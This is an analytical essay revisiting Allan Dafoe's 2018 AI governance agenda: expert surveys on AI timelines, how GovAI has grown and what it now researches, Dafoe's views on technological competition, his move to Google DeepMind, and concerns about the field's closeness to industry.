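However, the Council on Foreign Relations found broad agreement among foreign policy experts that AI laboratories were already gaining power relative to the public sector (*CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, 2026). This shift may lead governments to try harder to control the laboratories.

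### What AI researchers expected

Dafoe said nobody knew how soon human-level AI would arrive. For a rough idea, he used a survey he had helped run. The survey, published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), went to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 of them replied in May and June 2016. Respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

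Each researcher gave three pairs of dates and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each researcher's answers and averaged the curves. The average gave a 10% chance within nine years and a 50% chance within 45. In the interview, Dafoe rounded this to about 10% within 10 years and 30% within 25.

These numbers are less reliable than they look. In the agenda, Dafoe attributed similar figures to the median respondent, but the published forecast is an average. If nine researchers say 1% and one says 91%, the average is 10% and the median is 1%. Adamczewski (2024) adds in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the result depends on judgement calls about how to fit and combine the curves.

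The wording of the question affects the forecasts even more. When the same group asked again in 2023, respondents put the 50% point 17 years away if they named a year for a given probability, but 34 years away if they gave a probability for a given year. They also expected machines to take over every occupation decades later than every task, although the two are nearly the same.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report how the answers changed:

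| Survey year | Respondents | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2025 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2027 | 2047 |

The forecast's midpoint barely changed over six years, then shifted by 13 years in a single year. The organisers had expanded the survey from two publication venues to six by 2023, but found that this made little difference to the results. Katja Grace, who led the surveys, still calls the forecasts rough estimates in AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

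Experts disagree as much as ever. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel about AI that could outperform most professionals at non-physical work. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100 and, if that happened, put the likely date at 2050. That implies roughly a 40% chance by 2050. Six months later, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts said superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027.

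### Scoring the forecasts

Respondents to the 2016 survey gave a 10% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2025, the survey's first date. That didn't happen, which doesn't refute the forecast, because something with a 10% chance should fail to happen nine times out of ten. The outcome also does little to distinguish good forecasters from bad ones. Someone who said 1% gave this outcome a probability of 99%, compared with 90% for someone who said 10%, so the evidence favours the 1% forecast by a factor of only 1.1. Dafoe's own ten-year period does not end until late 2027.

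We learn more from many forecasts about smaller events. The median forecast in the 2023 survey was that AI would take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. In the December 2024 survey, Todd reports, the median answer was about 2054. But in September 2026, Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. If the chance of success is the same every year, a 27-year median implies about a 7% chance within three years. The result was therefore surprising, but one such result isn't enough to discredit the survey.

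Other forecasts were also too low. Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. He found that members of the public and superforecasters (people with strong records on geopolitical questions) underestimated progress most. AI experts did better, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. These errors are not independent, because one unexpected advance can make several forecasts wrong, but together they are good evidence that most people expected too little progress.

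Progress has been slower than some people expected. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario of very fast progress in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they predicted. They later raised this estimate to about 75%.

Dafoe's reasons for expecting surprises have held up better than the survey's dates. He described the Atari game *Frostbite*, which AI could barely play until the middle of 2015. Extending that trend would have put human-level play between 2050 and 2100, but AI reached it by the end of that year. He also suggested that many abilities might share a common factor, so that one advance would bring several others. Language models fit that suggestion well, because they learn to write, translate and program from much the same training.

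### Millions of copies

Dafoe gave another reason to expect sudden change. He said training an AI system took between 1 million and 100 million times as much computing power as running it. A developer that had just trained the first human-level AI could therefore use the same computers to run perhaps 10 million copies.

This depends on what "running it" means. Suppose the training computers perform *F* operations per second and one copy needs *f*. They can run *F/f* copies at once. If training lasts *T* hours, it uses 10 million times as much computing power as one copy running for those same *T* hours only when *F/f* is 10 million. But if the comparison is with one task that takes *t* hours, the number of copies is:

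10,000,000 × t/T

For a one-hour task and 30 days of training, that comes to about 14,000 copies. Dafoe did not say which comparison he meant. His larger number is still plausible, since Ord cites an estimate of "millions" from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

Ord explains that the number might fall because of inference scaling, in which developers improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer each time someone uses it. If each copy needs 100 times as much computing power, the same machines can run only 100,000 copies instead of 10 million. The first human-level systems might even cost more than human workers, which would give people time to study them. Bengio and colleagues confirm that developers have relied on this technique for large recent gains, and *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that it can use as much computing power as a small training run.

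Developers can also use the extra computation during training. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's later Go program, searched through thousands of possible moves, and its developers then trained the underlying model to predict the result of that search without searching. Repeating this made the model stronger, while it still took little computation to run. If human-level AI is developed this way, Ord's reason for expecting fewer copies largely no longer applies.

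Even ten thousand copies can do a great deal of work. Live Science reported that about 10,000 agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours. That adds up to about a century of working time for one agent.

### The internet as a data overhang

In the interview, Dafoe's best example of a data overhang was the internet, which held books and other writing that no machine could yet understand.

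That was a good guess. Developers trained later language models on huge amounts of internet text, and the models gained abilities across many subjects. However, Dafoe imagined a machine already capable enough to read the books, whereas these models became capable largely by training on such text.

The change also took years. Data was plentiful, but developers needed more computing power to use it. Ord cites an estimate that the computing power they used for this training grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024. This fits the agenda's model, in which the scarcest input limits progress.

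Good text may now be the scarce input. Ord estimates that the indexed web holds about 30 times as much unused text as developers needed for a model like GPT-4, but much of that text is poor. He cites court documents in which Meta's team called LibGen, a collection of pirated books, "essential" to matching the best models. Developers can instead have AI generate mathematical proofs and computer programs, check which ones work, and train new models on those. That would let them keep adding data after the best human writing runs out, at least in subjects where a machine can check the answer.

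## How have GovAI and its field changed since?

In the interview, Dafoe spoke of almost a dozen researchers at GovAI, but at the end of that year GovAI (2018) counted five full-time core researchers. The larger number probably included affiliates, who often visited from universities such as Yale and ETH Zurich. Two new hires, Jade Leung and Markus Anderljung, together filled one and a half full-time project manager positions.

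In 2021 GovAI left Oxford University to become a non-profit. Dafoe moved to DeepMind the same year, and the new director was Ben Garfinkel, a GovAI researcher who had written with him on the balance between attack and defence. The charity Effective Ventures hosted GovAI for the next few years, which is presumably why GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes 2025 as its "first full year as an independent organization".

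GovAI left FHI before the institute closed on 16 April 2024. According to FHI, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped the institute from hiring or raising money in 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. GovAI could hardly have grown if it had stayed.

In 2025 GovAI's research team grew from 11 people to 17, and its full-time staff, including visitors, from about 30 to 40. Spending almost doubled to $11.9 million, about 60% of it on staff. The British office moved from Oxford to London that April, and GovAI planned another office in Washington. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, had awarded FHI £13.3 million by the end of 2018 and still funds GovAI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy also contribute.

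### A way into the field

Newcomers to the field in 2018 had no established career path. In the interview, Dafoe advised them to look for a niche where they had a comparative advantage and to consider working in academia. He also suggested "disentangling research", which turns a vague worry into problems that others can study.

GovAI now runs much of the pipeline that was missing. Its fellows spend three months on a supervised research project, its research scholars stay for a year, and a twelve-week part-time course teaches AI policy to people with other jobs. The fellowship has become very hard to get into, as figures from GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) and the following year's report show:

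| Year | Applications | Fellows | Applications per place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 670 | about 24 | 28 |
| 2024 | 9,700 | 36 | 269 |
| 2025 | 18,000 | 81 | 222 |

The 2023 number of fellows is calculated from the 50% rise that GovAI reported for 2024. For 2025, Garfinkel's introduction gives 74 fellows, but the 125% rise reported elsewhere in the document implies 81. Either way, the shortage is now of places and supervisors. Some of the 18,000 applicants may have been only mildly curious, since a fourteenfold jump in one year is hard to explain by serious interest alone.

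A year after finishing the fellowship, about 60% of alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance. In a 2024 survey, the average respondent thought it had advanced their career by a year and raised their future impact by 50%. The survey answers are guesses about what would have happened otherwise, and anyone who beats 200 other applicants would probably have done well anyway. Following the applicants who narrowly missed a place would be a better test of its effect.

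Dafoe's advice about academia has held up worst. Some alumni go on to graduate study, but GovAI's list of prominent destinations is mostly governments, think tanks and AI companies. The two project managers from 2018 followed the same route. Leung went to OpenAI and is now chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute. Anderljung directs GovAI's policy and research, and helped draft the EU's code of practice as a vice-chair. Dafoe's advice about comparative advantage has held up better, partly because it is so general. GovAI says the field urgently needs people who don't do research, and for 2026 it planned a fellowship track for experienced fundraisers, event organisers and communications staff.

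### What GovAI studies now

GovAI's workstreams for 2025 fit the agenda's technical and political clusters fairly well:

| Workstream | Example from 2025 | Closest topic in the agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | How outsiders could check that companies follow their safety frameworks | Safety standards and compliance |
| Threat modelling | How much AI raises the risk of an epidemic | Forecasting dangerous abilities |
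| US policy | Whether data centres cost less in the Emirates than in America | Industrial policy |
| Economics of AI | How many of a company's tasks language models could affect | Jobs and inequality |
| Regulatory design | How many models will exceed computing thresholds by 2028 | Measuring inputs to AI |
| Agent governance | Protocols that tie an AI agent to its user | No close match |

Research on companies and regulators grew most, while research on bargaining between great powers shrank, although Dafoe had emphasized international security. The ten main outputs GovAI described for 2018 included a model of attack and defence, a study of China's AI strategy and a syllabus on international security. For 2025, it listed 28 papers and reports. Judging by their titles, seven are about AI agents, and only one, on how countries might share AI's benefits, is mainly about relations between states.

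There was little work on ideal governance to begin with, and it has nearly disappeared. In 2018 Nick Bostrom, Dafoe and Carrick Flynn wrote about what policy for superintelligent AI should aim at, and Bostrom wrote separately about a world in which some invention almost certainly devastates civilisation. Neither paper has an obvious successor on the 2025 list, though the paper on sharing benefits comes closest. GovAI and Bostrom were both at FHI in 2018, so part of this change came from GovAI leaving the institute.

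Three of GovAI's current subjects barely figured in the agenda. One is the safety framework, a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Dafoe had expected standards, but not that companies would write their own first. His concern about races has reappeared in these policies. GovAI researchers examined clauses that let a company relax its safeguards because a competitor has released a comparable model. Such a clause is reasonable for one company, since its caution achieves little if a competitor's model poses the same danger. But if every company has one, a single careless release could loosen safeguards across the industry.

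Regulators also use training-compute thresholds, which trigger extra duties when a developer trains a model with more than a certain amount of computing power. Under the EU's AI Act, a model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The agenda treated computing power mainly as something to measure. GovAI researchers and others later argued that it is also unusually easy to govern, because outsiders can detect it, count it and deny access to it. The inference scaling Ord describes weakens these thresholds, because they count only the computing power used in training.

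The other new subject is agent infrastructure, meaning shared technical systems outside an AI agent that govern its dealings with others. If someone tells an agent to place a fraudulent order, training the agent to follow its user's wishes doesn't help the seller, who needs to know which person is responsible. Alan Chan and colleagues at GovAI and elsewhere proposed tying agents to users through existing login systems, along with ways to shape agents' interactions and to detect and undo harmful actions. Dafoe understandably didn't discuss this subject in 2018, when few AI agents did anything outside games and laboratories.

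### From questions to estimates

GovAI's methods have changed as much as its subjects. In a 2025 report on bioterrorism, Luca Righetti took tests that AI companies already run on their models' biological knowledge and asked what a given result would mean for the public. He built a simple model from historical cases, expert judgement and the frequency of comparable events. In his model, if AI raised by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. GovAI equates this with 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion in damage.

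We can work backwards from these figures to the size of epidemic he had in mind:

12,000 / (0.010 − 0.0015) ≈ 1.4 million deaths

Over ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would rise from about 1.5% to 9.6%. This partly fills a gap in Dafoe's 2017 argument for working on AI risk, which included no estimate of what the work would achieve. A safeguard that removed half of the added risk would save about 6,000 expected lives a year, a figure that a government can compare with the safeguard's cost.

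The weak point of Righetti's estimate is that it assumes a 10-point rise, and whether AI causes one is a separate question. Six subject experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the report arrived at similar median estimates, but all of them were very uncertain. Their agreement is also weaker evidence than agreement among people who worked separately, because they had read the same model. In a related forecasting project, GovAI researchers and others found that language models had already passed capability thresholds that experts had not expected them to reach until after 2030.

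A trial of AI in legal work gives firmer evidence on a narrower question. Daniel Schwarcz, GovAI's Sam Manning and colleagues gave advanced law students six legal tasks and randomly assigned them to use a legal research tool that retrieves documents, a general reasoning model, or no AI. Random assignment prevented better students from choosing the AI groups. Productivity rose by 34–140% on most of the tasks. If that means more work of the same quality per hour, each of those tasks would take about 25–58% less time. The trial didn't measure whether law firms would then hire fewer lawyers, charge less or take on more cases.

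GovAI's people were already doing some empirical work in 2018, including the survey of AI researchers. But nobody could have run the legal trial then, because no AI system could draft a usable legal letter. The agenda was limited to questions about how AI might affect work, but researchers can now begin to measure the effects.

### Why Dafoe thinks technology is hard to steer

In 2022 Dafoe restated his view of the field in "AI Governance: Overview and Theoretical Lenses", a chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*. He kept four groups of extreme risk, but combined totalitarianism with inequality and social turbulence. He also compared controlling AI to the older political problem of controlling corporations, armies and parties, for which societies have only patchy methods that sometimes fail badly. He expected the two problems to become entangled as AI makes such organisations more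 powerful.

The chapter's theory treats AI as a general-purpose technology, an information technology and an intelligence technology, and uses these "lenses" to find history worth learning from. Technologies such as steam power and electricity made countries richer while hurting people who depended on the old ways of working. Dafoe noted that the last two centuries went well for workers and liberal institutions, arguably because new technology depended on them. That protection could disappear if AI can replace workers.

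Dafoe went further in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, where he returned to the subject of his doctorate, technological determinism. This is the idea that technology develops largely regardless of what people want. The scholars he trained among rejected it because when they studied any invention closely, they found people arguing and making choices. Dafoe thinks they were right about the details but could not explain long, steady trends, such as the growing number of transistors on a chip.

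Dafoe's explanation is competition. A society can ignore a new technology until a rival gains much from it, and then it must adopt the technology or lose ground. An old saying in the field is that technology merely opens a door. Dafoe adds that military and economic competition "forces us through".

His main example is Japan, which he had also used in 2018. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, the government brought gunsmiths together and paid them not to make guns, and Japan kept largely to itself for some 200 years. It could do so only as long as stronger countries left it alone. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade. After fifteen years of upheaval, the new Meiji government set out to learn everything it could from Western industry.

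Dafoe overstates his case when he says that Japan forgot how to make firearms, since historians have found that many Japanese farmers kept guns to protect their crops. His argument holds without that claim, because Japan's weapons had still fallen far behind. The bigger problem is that a single case is limited evidence. Dafoe chose Japan because it was an unusually clean example, and Wiblin pointed out that the sea had given it freedom that a country on the Asian steppe would not have had. A harder test would be technologies that countries have turned down despite their military value. Most countries able to build nuclear weapons have not done so, though Dafoe could answer that alliances protect many of them much as the sea protected Japan.

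This view affects what he thinks AI governance can do. He discussed the hope of developing protective technologies before dangerous ones, like inventing the seat belt before the car. He called this a very important idea and said that AI safety research depends on it. But anyone trying it must find two workable paths, which is hard enough that companies would pay well for the answer, and then predict where each one leads. Dafoe therefore wants people to put their effort where competition will not simply counteract it.

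### Advising from inside Google

Dafoe's reason for joining DeepMind is in tension with all this. He had been informally advising its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and its co-founder Shane Legg, and thought he could help more if he understood their decisions from inside the company. He told 80,000 Hours that at turning points in history a great deal depends on who is in the room and what ideas they bring. Yet competition should leave leaders the least choice at a company racing to build AI. The two claims are compatible if competition decides the outcome over decades but leaves leaders some choice over months, and the value of his move depends on how much.

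By 2025 his team was testing Google's models for dangerous capabilities, and its work had led to Google's Frontier Safety Framework. The team also advised on regulation and tried to anticipate problems with more powerful AI. Dafoe has since become Google DeepMind's senior director of frontier strategy and governance, according to a 20 March 2026 copy of his homepage in Longterm Wiki's *Allan Dafoe*. GovAI's *Allan Dafoe* still lists him as director of frontier safety and governance. A Google DeepMind recruitment notice uses the team's newer name and describes the safety teams as its partners, which suggests that other people may now run the capability tests.

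Google then reorganised the people around him. On 5 August, Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Hassabis was leaving the post amid model delays and several senior departures. Later that month, DIGITIMES (2026) reported in *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* that about 90 people working on AI responsibility would move from DeepMind to Google's global affairs organisation in early September. These staff assess risks from Google's Gemini models, including chemical, biological and nuclear threats, according to Darth Sahara's *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026) on the Russian site iXBT.

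It is unconfirmed whether Dafoe or his team moved with them. The responsibility teams were among his team's partners, so the change probably affected his work even if he didn't move. Hassabis's departure from the post matters more to Dafoe's original plan, because influence that depends on advising one person can end when that person leaves the job.

### Too close to the companies?

DIGITIMES reported that some people inside Google feared the move would make the responsibility team less independent and less able to identify risks, because it brought the team closer to the company's lobbyists. Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee, had already raised a broader concern in 2021, arguing that the largest technology companies control so much data, computing power and money that they can steer what academics study.

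GovAI's researchers give AI companies feedback on their safety frameworks, and its fellows have gone on to Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. GovAI names no AI company among its 2025 funders, but it is indirectly linked to Anthropic through two of them. Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune provides most of Coefficient Giving's money, both invested in Anthropic in 2021.

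The usual defence is that someone without access to a company, who has never seen how it decides to release a model, will struggle to write rules for it. GovAI's researchers have also argued for outside compliance reviews, helped write a paper arguing that companies' own evaluations are not enough, and criticised the clauses about competitors. Two of its board members, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, were on the OpenAI board that removed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023. This is decent evidence that GovAI will criticise companies, but weaker evidence about which questions it doesn't address. None of the 28 titles from 2025 is about whether companies should slow down or stop. But Dafoe already thought in 2017 that stopping was politically infeasible, so company influence need not be the reason.

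Others may object that GovAI now works on whatever officials need this year. Its stated mission is to help decision-makers, and Garfinkel reports a growing number of requests for advice. Few ministers will ask how to keep a global AI authority from becoming a tyranny, so an organisation that mostly answers requests will rarely work on that question.

Dafoe had already answered this complaint in the 2022 chapter by recommending "scalable governance", meaning work on today's problems that will also help with extreme ones later. This defends some of GovAI's projects well. Outside compliance reviews would matter even more if models became much more dangerous, and people will need practice at running the reviews. It is harder to see how comparing the cost of data centres in America and the Emirates would help with extreme problems. Dafoe also answered the opposite complaint, that people who worry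 about extreme risks neglect present harms, by saying that the two kinds of work often overlap.

Problems that once seemed distant have also become more immediate. The agenda's opening scenario included AI superhuman at AI research, and in 2026 GovAI planned to start studying how AI research might be automated. It also planned to study how states use AI, including in their armed forces, which would bring back part of the agenda's work on international security. It announced no plans to work on ideal governance.
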